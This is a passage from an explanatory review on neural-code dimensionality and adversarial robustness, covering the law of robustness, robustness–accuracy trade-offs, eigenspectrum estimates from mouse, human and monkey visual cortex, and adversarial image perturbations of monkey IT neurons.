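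Experiments could distinguish between the explanations. If noise sets the slope, dimming the same pictures should steepen the spectrum. If smoothness sets it, the spectrum should steepen when the pictures vary along fewer dimensions (smaller d). The energy theory also makes the second prediction, because its optimum lies at the same bound, so varying only d cannot distinguish it from the smoothness theory.

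### More parameters allow a smoother fit

In machine learning, the best-known theorem on capacity and robustness is about parameters. The universal law of robustness, by Bubeck and Sellke, limits the Lipschitz constant of a network, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If the network is differentiable, this equals the highest value that the Jacobian's largest singular value reaches anywhere. Apart from constants and logarithms, a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least

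√(nd/p)

The MNIST collection has 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. A network with 60,000 parameters, about enough to fit them, would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 by this formula. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

The proof bounds the probability that one fixed smooth function matches random labels of +1 and −1. On suitable high-dimensional data, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it cannot be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

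Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough. Their construction gives each training example its own unit, whose response falls from its maximum at that example to zero at a distance of 1. The network multiplies each response by its example's label and adds the results. It needs no parameters beyond the n(d + 1) numbers that specify the examples and their labels.

Every unit in this construction is active for exactly one of the n training examples, so the eigenspectrum across those examples is flat and the participation ratio is n − 1. Yet the network's output changes slowly with its input, so a network can have a low Lipschitz constant without giving up dimensions. This particular network is useless in practice, because most new inputs lie too far from every training example to activate any unit.

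The law has three conditions. One is that the labels contain real noise, since otherwise a small smooth function might fit them perfectly. Another is that the parameters are not enormous, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this restriction for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. It proves the law that earlier researchers had conjectured for such networks, up to a logarithmic factor.

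The remaining condition, isoperimetry, requires smooth functions to stay close to their average on nearly all the data. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied data that meet a weaker version of this condition, which allows more frequent large deviations. The original law still holds when the number of parameters is not much larger than the number of examples. Beyond that, the guaranteed minimum can weaken to about n√d/p, and Peter found distributions for which it does. A smooth fit of such data may need only about n√d parameters, so the factor of d in the original law depends partly on the data.

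Even where the law applies in full, having enough parameters does not guarantee a robust network. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simple models of wide networks. One, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, remained non-robust no matter how many parameters it had. The other became robust at about nd parameters, which is consistent with the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the digits really vary along 15 to 150 dimensions, the law predicts that a robust classifier needs 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training examples and sensitivity to changes of a given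 total length, whereas the experiments tested new images and limited the change at each pixel. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. In 2021, the networks that researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion.

### Robustness against accuracy

Even a network of unlimited size may face a conflict between robustness and accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an invented classification task. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to the class times a small number η, plus noise of variance 1.

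With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature alone barely predicts the class, but their average identifies it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so the average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

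No classifier can do much better at both. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples is wrong on at most 1% of them. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. Under attack, the other 95% of examples look the same as those cases, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. This limit comes from the task, so more data or a bigger network would not help.

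Tsipras and colleagues found a related pattern in trained networks. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, most clearly for MNIST digits, but reduced it when the full datasets were used.

In the invented task, the robust classifier ignores 10,000 useful features and keeps one. This is the clearest theoretical case of robustness reducing capacity, measured by the number of features used. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar result for its own models, where the trade-off comes entirely from features that are useful but not robust.

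The main reply is that real images are not like this task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared the usual attack size with the smallest distance between training images of different classes. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Largest change allowed per pixel | Smallest distance between classes |
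|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy examples. In every dataset the distance is more than twice the attack size, so an attacker cannot move an image halfway to another class. A classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are separated in this way, such a classifier exists and comes from a function with a limited local slope. Their theorem does not apply to the invented task, because the noisy classes in that task overlap.

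This result shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets, but the separation it relies on is easy to achieve, because two unrelated photographs almost always differ by at least 0.2 at some pixel. The proof also uses distances to every image a class could contain, whereas a learner has only a sample of those images.

Trained networks still showed a large trade-off. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study got 93.8% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The most robust network, trained with a method that rewards local smoothness, got 84.5% of unaltered images and 48.6% of attacked ones right. Yang and colleagues attributed much of the gap to poor generalization. A network given standard adversarial training was right on about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during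 training, raised the best score on attacked images to 52.3% and left accuracy on unaltered images about the same.

Later theory supports the distinction between a robust classifier that exists and one that a network can learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for a dataset of any size, there are families of tasks in which every task has a perfectly robust classifier and a simple learning method finds a perfectly accurate one. Yet any learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, barely better than guessing between two classes. These tasks lack enough data, and neither a flatter nor a steeper eigenspectrum would make up for that.

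*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) recounts a proof by Frei and colleagues that gradient-based training of two-layer ReLU networks can settle on an accurate but non-robust classifier even when a robust one exists. It also describes feature averaging, in which training blends several predictive directions into a single non-robust solution. Keeping those directions separate might make such a network more robust, and would mean using more dimensions rather than fewer.

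## Recordings from mouse visual cortex

The smoothness, noise and energy theories are all attempts to explain the same measurement, the slope of the eigenspectrum in mouse V1. Stringer and colleagues made that measurement for *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* by imaging about 10,000 neurons at once in awake mice. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. Each mouse saw 2,800 natural images twice, and the team made seven such recordings.

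Measuring the far end of the spectrum requires recording the responses of many neurons to many images. The responses of 100 neurons span at most 100 dimensions, and responses to 2,800 images, measured from their mean, span at most 2,799. With few neurons or few images, the recorded activity will look low-dimensional even if the brain's activity is not.

### Separating signal from noise

A neuron in V1 rarely responds identically to the same image twice. This variability, or noise, has its own eigenspectrum, and ordinary principal component analysis mixes it with the signal, the part of the response that the images cause. Suppose the signal variance falls as 1/n and noise adds 0.01 to every component. Noise then makes up 1% of the variance in the first component, half in the hundredth and 91% in the thousandth. The measured spectrum levels off, so the code appears to have many more dimensions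 than it does.

Throwing away the weak components would not help, because there is no fundamental reason for strong components to be signal and weak ones noise, according to Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data*, a tutorial on these methods. Stringer and colleagues used the second showing of each image instead. Their method, cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), has three steps:

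1. Find the principal components of the responses to the first showing of all the images.
2. Project the responses from both showings onto these components. Each image now has two numbers per component, one from each showing.
3. For each component, calculate the covariance of the two sets of numbers across all the images.

That covariance estimates the signal variance. Along a given component, the response to an image is s + e₁ at the first showing and s + e₂ at the second, where s is the signal and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If e₁ and e₂ are unrelated, every term containing either one in the product of the two responses averages to zero, and only the variance of s remains. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, ordinary analysis gives 5 and cvPCA gives 1.

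Stringer and colleagues fitted a power law to components 11 to 500 and obtained an exponent of 1.04 ± 0.02. Because this is close to the smoothness bound for natural images, they concluded that V1 uses about as many dimensions as a smooth code can. The margin of 0.02 reflects variation among the seven recordings, so it doesn't account for any error the method made equally in all of them.

### Ruling out the pictures

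The variances of the principal components of natural images also fall roughly as 1/n, so the slope in V1 might result from the images. To test this, Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which removed the slope from the input. The responses still followed a power law with an exponent close to 1.

Two more controls removed subtler properties of photographs. In one, the team showed only the part of each image in the region of the visual field that the recorded neurons covered, which excluded correlations between distant parts of a scene. In the other, they replaced the photographs with sparse noise, a scattering of light and dark spots without the edges, textures or objects of a natural scene. A power law appeared in both cases.

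These controls indicate that the power law arises in the visual system, but they do not distinguish between the theories, because a brain that saves energy or suppresses noise could also impose its own slope on its responses to whitened pictures.

### Testing the theorem with simpler stimuli

Because the bound is 1 + 2/d, the theorem predicts steeper spectra for stimuli that vary in fewer ways. Stringer and colleagues reduced their photographs to mixtures of eight basic patterns (d = 8) or four (d = 4). For d = 1, they used gratings, striped patterns that differed only in direction.

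| Dimensions of the stimuli (d) | Bound for a smooth code | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.51 |

All three exponents exceed their bounds, and they rise as d falls. This is better evidence for smoothness than the original result, because the need for finite total variance cannot explain an exponent of 3.51.

The one-dimensional test is the coarsest because it used only 32 gratings. The neural responses to them have at most 31 principal components with nonzero variance, so the fitted power law covers a short range. If the gratings were spaced evenly around a full circle, they would be 11.25 degrees apart, and the experiment could not detect roughness in the responses on a finer scale.

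The measured exponents are also well above the bounds, by 0.24, 0.15 and 0.51. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the code is smooth than that it is as high-dimensional as smoothness allows. The energy theory predicts the same trend.

### Why cvPCA can misjudge the slope

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) made the first serious challenge to the exponent in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They accept that cvPCA removes noise from the variance along each component, but argue that noise also affects the choice of components, because its first step finds the directions in which signal and noise together vary most.

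Noise can distort cvPCA's estimate of the signal spectrum, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, while noise has a variance of 20 along the diagonal between them. Because of the noise, principal component analysis finds a first component about 41 degrees away from the signal's true one. With unlimited images, cvPCA measures the signal variance along the two wrong directions exactly, and so gives a spectrum of 2.7 and 2.3 instead of the true 4 and 1.

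The total is still 5, but each estimate is now a weighted average of the true variances, so the spectrum looks too flat. More images would not correct this, because the error comes from the direction of the noise. The error disappears only if signal and noise are strongest along the same directions, in the same order. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, a paper on a different way to separate signal from noise, repeats this criticism of cvPCA.

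Pospisil and Pillow simulated 1,000 neurons responding to 500 stimuli, each shown twice, to test how much this matters. cvPCA recovered the right exponent when there was little noise, but when the noise was strong, its estimates for the first components were far too low and the fitted exponent was wrong.

They then simulated data with the same signal and noise levels as the seven mouse recordings, using a signal that followed a known power law. The exponents from cvPCA were consistently too low. The error was smaller when signal and noise shared the same directions than when their directions were unrelated. Real neurons probably lie between these two cases.

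### Estimating a spectrum without finding its components

Pospisil and Pillow's alternative estimates the moments of the spectrum from the responses, which doesn't require knowing the principal components. The pth moment is the average of the variances after raising each to the power p, and together the moments determine the whole spectrum.

The second moment shows how noise drops out. Let a and a′ be the population's responses to one image at its two showings, and b and b′ its responses to another image, all measured from the mean. The dot product of two responses multiplies them neuron by neuron and adds the results. Now consider

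(a · b′) × (b · a′)

Each of the four responses appears exactly once and has its own independent noise, so the noise averages to zero. Over many pairs of images, this product averages λ₁² + λ₂² + …, the sum of the squared signal variances. Dividing this sum by the number of neurons gives the second moment. Longer chains of dot products give the higher moments. The noise does not bias the estimates, whatever its strength or directions, although strong noise makes them less precise.

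The next step is to choose a formula for the spectrum and adjust it until its moments match the estimates. Pospisil and Pillow call the method MEME, for "minimize eigenmoment error". In the simulations based on the mouse recordings, MEME recovered the correct exponent whether or not signal and noise shared directions.

MEME's estimates from the real recordings did not support a single power law. In one example, the best single power law had an exponent of 0.90, but its moments fell outside the confidence intervals of the measured moments. A broken power law, which has one exponent for the first components and another for the rest, fitted better in all seven recordings. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and averaged 1.20 for the rest. Pospisil and Pillow's own run of cvPCA on the same data gave an average exponent of 1.01.

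The table shows what this change does to a population with 10,000 dimensions, calculated from the rounded exponents.

| Components included | Share of variance, single power law (α = 1) | Share of variance, broken power law (0.5, then 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 86% |

The first ten components hold 30% of the variance in both cases, but the broken power law divides it more evenly among them, and its cumulative variance rises faster after the tenth. Pospisil and Pillow calculated that 357 components account for 75% of the signal variance on average, compared with 902 for a power law with an exponent of 1.

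V1 has far fewer dimensions by that count than Stringer and colleagues supposed, but more by the participation ratio, which is on average 1.68 times what the single power law predicts. The ratio is higher because it depends mostly on the largest variances, and these are more equal than the single power law predicts.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint, where Pospisil and Pillow described the dimensionality as both higher and lower, depending on the measure. In the version published in November 2025, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, they keep the broken power law but mainly describe the representation as "substantially lower-dimensional".

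The evidence for the tail exponent is weaker than the evidence that cvPCA is biased. With the rounded exponents, the components after the hundredth hold 36% of the variance but contribute less than 1% of the second moment, and even less of the higher moments. The moments therefore constrain the total variance in the tail, but barely constrain how it is distributed across components. The estimate of 1.2 depends on the assumption that the tail follows a single power law through the last component.

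Another group, using a third estimator, did find that signal variance in mouse V1 followed a single power law across more than 1,000 dimensions (*Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract).

### Ten strong components

If redundancy makes a code robust to noise, the components that many neurons share should be the most reliable. Pospisil and Pillow tested this by using 2,000 of the images to find the components and the rest to measure their reliability. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the first ten components averaged 7.7 times the ratio in a typical single neuron, and was at least 4.9 times as high in every recording. A later brain area could therefore read these ten signals much more easily than the signal of a typical neuron.

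Some of the ten components respond to familiar properties, such as the orientation of an edge or the fineness of a pattern, but others do not fit standard descriptions of V1. Models based on V1's classic cell types often explained less than a quarter of the signal variance in the strongest component, and up to half in some others. In the published version, both classical models and deep networks predicted the components over 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

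This result shows robustness to the brain's own noise, but it does not show how V1 would respond to a small image change designed to mislead it.

### How close is V1 to the limit?

A tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with a smooth code because it exceeds the theorem's bound whenever the input has more than ten dimensions. The shallow slope of the first ten components does not matter, because the theorem constrains only the tail of the spectrum.

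It is now harder to argue that V1 is as high-dimensional as smoothness allows. The bound, 1 + 2/d, would have to be about 1.2, which means the photographs would need an effective dimension d of about 10. This is an inference from the formula, and neither team reported it. Photographs might have an effective dimension that low if V1 ignores most of the ways they differ, but the available evidence suggests a higher number.

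Part of that evidence comes from *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reanalyzes the recordings by Stringer and colleagues. The paper estimates that the responses have an intrinsic dimension of about 150. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the responses vary, even when they lie on a curved surface. If the code is smooth and gives every image a different response, d would also be about 150, and the bound would be 1.013.

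That estimate depends on the number of images. For random subsets of 32 images, the intrinsic dimension was about 15. The estimate describes how the responses to a limited collection of photographs are arranged, which is not quite the d in the theorem. But even d = 15 gives a bound of only 1.13.

The revised exponent poses the same problem for the energy theory, whose optimum in an infinite population is also 1 + 2/d. Tatsukawa and Teramae recalculated the Fisher information for a broken power law and found that it still rises as either exponent falls. Their conclusion that flatter spectra carry more information therefore still holds, but it does not explain why the brain's exponent would fall no lower than 1.2.

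Input noise is a more natural explanation for the break, since efficient coding of noisy inputs already predicts a spectrum that is flatter at first and steeper in the tail. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that input noise could produce a broken power law without requiring the code to be smooth. They did not fit a noise model to the recordings, so this explanation still needs a quantitative test.

### Later estimates from the original team

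The closest thing to a reply from Stringer's team concerns spontaneous activity, which neurons produce when the animal sees no stimulus. The team had earlier found an exponent of about 1.14 for this activity. In *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), including Stringer, used better recordings and a revised method and found exponents between 0.7 and 0.85 in V1 and across the brain.

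cvPCA needs repeated stimuli, so it cannot be used on spontaneous activity. The team's older method, SVCA, instead compares two groups of neurons recorded at the same time and keeps only the activity they share. It finds the shared components in one part of the recording and measures their variances in another. In the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026), the team explains that noise makes the weak components hard to find, so their measured variances are too low and the exponent is too high.

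This error is the opposite of the one Pospisil and Pillow found in cvPCA, but both arise because noise distorts the components. The strongest components lose variance to weaker ones, which flattens the start of the spectrum. Weak components can also lose variance to thousands of directions beyond the fitted range, which steepens the end. The net effect depends on the noise, the amount of data and the range of the fit.

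Pospisil and Pillow's simulations are the more relevant evidence for the natural images, because they reproduced the signal and noise levels of those recordings and used the original fitting procedure. Still, the team's recordings of spontaneous activity show how easily an exponent can change. When the team went step by step from its newer recordings back to slower ones with an older calcium indicator, the exponent changed gradually. Switching the microscope was the only step that made no difference.

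The theorem concerns responses to stimuli, so an exponent below 1 in spontaneous activity does not show that V1's responses to images are non-smooth. But such an exponent does affect what a power law can prove. In the published version of the paper, Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show that similar spectra arise in a simple model of randomly connected neurons that receive independent noise. Connections between any two neurons are equally strong in both directions, and the connections are just weak enough to keep activity from growing without limit. The model does not require a smooth representation of the outside world.

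The hippocampal area CA1, which is important for memory, was an exception. Its exponent was about 0.5 and did not change after the team shuffled the data, which suggests that its neurons act almost independently. The team proposes that this near-independence may maximize how much information CA1 can store. If so, the balance between capacity and redundancy differs between brain areas.

### Many dimensions from a few latent variables

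A long spectrum can also come from a few latent variables, hidden quantities that each influence many neurons at once. Kenneth Harris and Matteo Carandini, two of the original authors, explored this possibility with Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (2025), which examines how many latent variables are needed to account for the recorded activity.

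In the simplest model, the neurons sit on a ring, and the network's state is an angle that turns steadily around it. Two latent variables, the cosine and sine of this angle, determine the input to every neuron. Each neuron is on when its input is positive and off when the input is negative, so it is active for half of every turn.

The neurons' inputs have two dimensions, but their outputs have infinitely many in an infinitely large network. The output variances come in pairs proportional to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, which is a power law with an exponent of 2. The first pair holds 81% of the variance. The remaining dimensions add no information about the world, because they come from the abrupt switching of the neurons. This abruptness also makes the code rough, so its exponent can be below 3, the bound for a single angle.

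Schmutz and colleagues propose a formula for a broader class of models. Suppose d latent variables are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and each neuron receives a random mixture of them. Its output is zero below a threshold, and above it rises as the pth power of the distance from the threshold. The exponent should then be

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

They could not prove this in general, but simulations with two, three and four latent variables agreed with it. In the formula, p is 0 for on–off neurons and 1 for neurons whose output rises linearly. An exponent of 1.2 could come from 6 latent variables with p = 0, 16 with p = 1 or 26 with p = 2, so the spectrum alone does not determine p or the number of latent variables.

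The formula also agrees with the smoothness theorem. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, so the theorem's bound is 1 + 2/(d − 1). The formula gives exactly this value at p = 1/2, where the neuron's output rises so sharply at its threshold that its average squared sensitivity becomes infinite.

Schmutz and colleagues recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in V1 and neighbouring visual areas to count latent variables in real brains. The mice saw 320 moving gratings or 1,866 natural images, or spent 10 to 15 minutes without a stimulus. An artificial network compressed the activity of 500 neurons into a small number of latent variables and used them to predict the activity of 1,000 other neurons. Each neuron's prediction had to be a weighted sum of the latent variables passed through a simple nonlinear function, as in the formula. For the gratings and images, the two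 groups' activity came from different showings of the same grating or image, which removed activity unrelated to the stimulus.

The table gives the average number of latent variables needed to reach 95% of the variance that the models could explain. The linear model leaves out the nonlinear function.

| Condition | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
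| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The responses to gratings fit the proposal well. A few latent variables are enough to describe them, and some of these variables resemble the sine and cosine of the grating's direction. A linear model needs more than twice as many dimensions.

Schmutz and colleagues conclude that nonlinear neurons turn a few latent variables into high-dimensional activity, but their evidence from spontaneous activity is weaker than they suggest. The linear model needed almost as few dimensions as the nonlinear one. The 95% threshold also covers only the variance that the models predicted. If spontaneous activity followed a power law with the older exponent of 1.14 over 1,000 dimensions, the first seven components would hold only about 47% of the variance. Most of the long tail may therefore be variance that neither model explained, and Schmutz and colleagues did not remeasure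 the tail.

For natural images, by contrast, the nonlinear model needed about 94 latent variables. The linear model needed fewer, but that figure is misleading because the linear model predicted less of the activity. V1's responses to natural images therefore do not seem to be high-dimensional just because neurons respond nonlinearly to a few latent variables. The intrinsic dimension of about 150 in the earlier recordings supports this conclusion.

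Each session provided only a few thousand training examples. Schmutz and colleagues caution that, with a larger dataset or a different kind of model, fewer latent variables could be enough to describe the recordings.

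## Recordings from monkeys and humans

The mouse recordings come from one area of one species and include no responses to adversarial images. Researchers have since looked for a similar spectrum in people and monkeys. In separate experiments, they have tested how strongly a small, well-chosen change to an image affects a primate's neurons and perception.

### A power law in human visual cortex

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Raj Gauthaman, Brice Ménard and Michael Bonner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people each saw about 10,000 photographs up to three times and reported whether they had seen each one before. The analysis covers 12,000 to 18,000 voxels per person. A voxel is a cube of brain, here 1.8 millimetres wide, that gives one measurement.

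Gauthaman and colleagues' method, like the cvPCA used for the mice, compares two showings of the same images to remove noise, but it also requires the result to hold for new images. They divided the images into eight groups and used seven to find the patterns of activity that the two showings shared most strongly. They then measured the covariance of the two showings along each pattern in the eighth group. A pattern that arose by chance has an expected covariance of zero on new images. They repeated this with each group in turn and averaged the results for neighbouring patterns, using about three bins for every tenfold increase in rank.

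The variances followed a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude, from the first component to the thousands. The exponent was 1.6 in one person and very similar in the others. When Gauthaman and colleagues shuffled the image labels, even the upper limit of the resulting spectra was about a tenth of the real signal.

The exponents of 1.6 in humans and 1.04 in mice do not show that the human code is steeper, because the slope depends on the method of analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis, cvPCA and the new method gave different slopes on the same person's data. The new method may also make the spectrum too steep, as SVCA did for spontaneous activity in mice, if weak components found in one set of images lose more of their variance in another than strong ones do. Binning leaves only 11 points for the whole spectrum, and Gauthaman and colleagues accept that a lognormal curve,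 or a power law that eventually cuts off, might fit as well.

The spectrum was similar in each visual area from V1 to the intermediate area V4, though it became slightly less steep from one to the next. This is evidence against the idea that successive stages of vision compress images into fewer and fewer dimensions. A frontal region that responds only weakly to images had a spectrum with a similar slope but about a tenth of the strength, which makes it harder to attribute the slope to the particular demands of vision.

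### How much people share

Two people could have identical spectra but use their dimensions to represent different things. To test for this, Gauthaman and colleagues compared people's responses to the 766 images that all eight had seen at least twice. For each rank, they calculated a correlation by dividing the covariance between two people by the geometric mean of their reliable variances. For example, if the variances were 4 and 1 and the covariance was 1.6, the correlation would be 0.8.

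The correlations were high across slightly more than two orders of magnitude of rank, though differences between people gradually increased towards the weaker components. The team had too few common images to look beyond this range. The shared spectrum had an exponent of about 1.5.

The shared patterns are in different places in different brains. When Gauthaman and colleagues matched voxels by anatomical position, they found only about ten shared dimensions. The others appeared only after they rotated one person's activity space to match the other's. Standard comparisons can miss these dimensions. One common method, which checks whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in each brain, gave nearly the same score when the team reduced one person's data to the first ten principal components.

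### What voxels leave out

A voxel of this size contains on the order of 100,000 neurons, and its signal reflects their combined activity. If half of them increase their activity in response to an image and the other half decrease theirs by the same amount, the average stays the same even though the neurons' activity has changed considerably. Any dimension in which neighbouring neurons differ can therefore disappear from the voxel's signal.

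The loss probably affects the tail of the spectrum most. Gauthaman and colleagues found that higher-ranked components vary over shorter distances across the cortex, down to the width of a voxel. If the trend continues below that width, averaging within each voxel removes the components that matter most for smoothness. Voxels could therefore have a steep spectrum even if the underlying neurons have a much flatter one.

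A spectrum alone cannot establish that a representation is smooth, even when it comes from individual neurons. The paper nevertheless describes the similar spectra as evidence that different people's representations are equally smooth.

The power law also appears in electrical recordings, so it is unlikely to be only an artifact of fMRI. Gauthaman and colleagues found one in the activity shared by two macaques that had viewed more than 22,000 images. The recordings came from 1,024 electrodes in V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects. Other recordings from macaque V1 gave an exponent of at least 1. The power law therefore seems to extend beyond mice, but its exact exponent in primates is uncertain.

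### Learning increases redundancy

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that redundancy rose with practice, although it should fall if the brain favours efficient codes. Two macaques learned to tell horizontal from vertical patterns, and to tell the two diagonals apart, in noisy images that lasted 1.6 seconds. Over the weeks of training, electrodes in V4 recorded an average of 34 units (single neurons, or a few neurons that the electrode cannot separate) in one animal and 83 in the other.

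Liu and colleagues first calculated how much Fisher information about the pattern a linear decoder could obtain from the population. They then shuffled the trials separately for each unit, which removed the correlations between units but kept each unit's own responses. Their measure of redundancy is the information after shuffling minus the information before shuffling. If the units fluctuate independently, the difference is zero.

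Redundancy began near zero and rose until about half of each unit's information was also present in other units. Redundancy was higher on days when the animal had learned the task better, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.74 in the four combinations of animal and task.

A loss of information in the population did not cause this. If ten neurons each carry one unit of information independently, the total is ten. After training, each might carry three units, but with half of the information redundant, so the total is 15 rather than 30. That is still more than before, and a later brain area that reads only one neuron gets three times as much. Liu and colleagues observed this general pattern. The information in individual neurons rose in all four cases, and the information in the recorded population rose in three.

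They propose that the brain combines sensory input with expectations. Once an animal has learned the task, its developing belief about the pattern feeds back to many sensory neurons, which then share information. In most cases, redundancy also increased during individual trials. When the same animals viewed the patterns passively on the same days, redundancy did not rise consistently with learning. Permanent changes in the connections from eye to cortex would have affected both conditions.

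These results are evidence against the claim that learning always makes sensory codes more efficient. Earlier studies often reported that learning or attention reduces the average correlation between neurons, but average correlation and redundancy are different quantities. In Liu and colleagues' data, redundancy rose while the average correlation did not change consistently.

We can learn much less about the eigenspectrum from these results. Liu and colleagues measured correlated variation between repeated showings, and cvPCA is designed to remove most of that variation. They also measured information about only one property, the orientation of a pattern. A population can carry redundant information about orientation while representing thousands of other properties in separate dimensions. They consider redundancy a by-product of inference, though they note that it might also make the code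 easier to read reliably. They did not test whether the trained animals were harder to fool.

### Attacks on single neurons

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested robustness directly by designing adversarial perturbations for 21 recording sites in monkey IT. An attack on an artificial network uses the network's derivatives, which nobody can measure in a brain, so the team attacked a model of the brain and showed the resulting images to the monkey.

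The model was an adversarially trained image classifier with an added layer that predicted the activity at each site. The team used it to find the small image changes that should affect a site most, recorded the real responses, retrained the model on them and repeated this with new images. The image changes became more effective over six days, and at the smallest size tested, the change in response grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. Random noise of the same size had much less effect.

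Guo and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation, ε, as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 150,528 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided each change in response by the standard deviation of that site's responses to ordinary images so that they could compare the sites with units in artificial networks.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary classifier, as expected if primate vision is robust. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison probably understates the monkey's sensitivity, because the attacks on the networks used the networks' exact derivatives, while the attacks on the monkey used an imperfect model.

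The perturbations could also reverse a site's preferences. Guo and colleagues took images from the category that a site responded to least (dogs, for one site) and altered them to increase its activity. On average, a change of size 4 made the response as strong as the one to the site's preferred category. At size 10, the sites fired an average of 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. Most of the altered images did not look like members of the preferred categories.

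To check whether people could see the smallest changes, the team showed them two images in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. With a perturbation of size 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a larger perturbation, with a size of 1.73.

### Why perception can be more stable than its neurons

Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox and suggested that either perception is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects the errors, in IT or in a later area. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is a paradox only if a few IT neurons determine which object an animal sees. If many neurons represent the object together, changing one neuron's response need not change what the animal sees. They added that robust neurons are neither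 necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

Averaging can make a later brain area less sensitive to an attack on a single neuron. Suppose the area averages N neurons, each with the same maximum sensitivity, g, to changes in the image. An attack of size ε on one neuron changes its response by gε. If the other neurons' responses don't change, the average changes by only gε/N. When N is 100, that is 1% of the change in the attacked neuron.

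An attacker can do better by targeting the average itself. If all the neurons are most sensitive to the same direction of image change, the average is as sensitive as a single neuron, and adding neurons gives no protection. If their most sensitive directions are at right angles, the average's greatest sensitivity is g/√N, where g is a single neuron's greatest sensitivity and N is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, this is g/10. Averaging therefore gives robustness only if the neurons respond alike to the object but are sensitive to different small image changes.

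Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, found that IT neurons differ at least partly in this way. They used an adversarially trained network to design image changes that would activate chosen sites in three monkeys, with about ten sites per experiment. In one experiment, they increased the activity of single target sites by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations while the other sites changed little.

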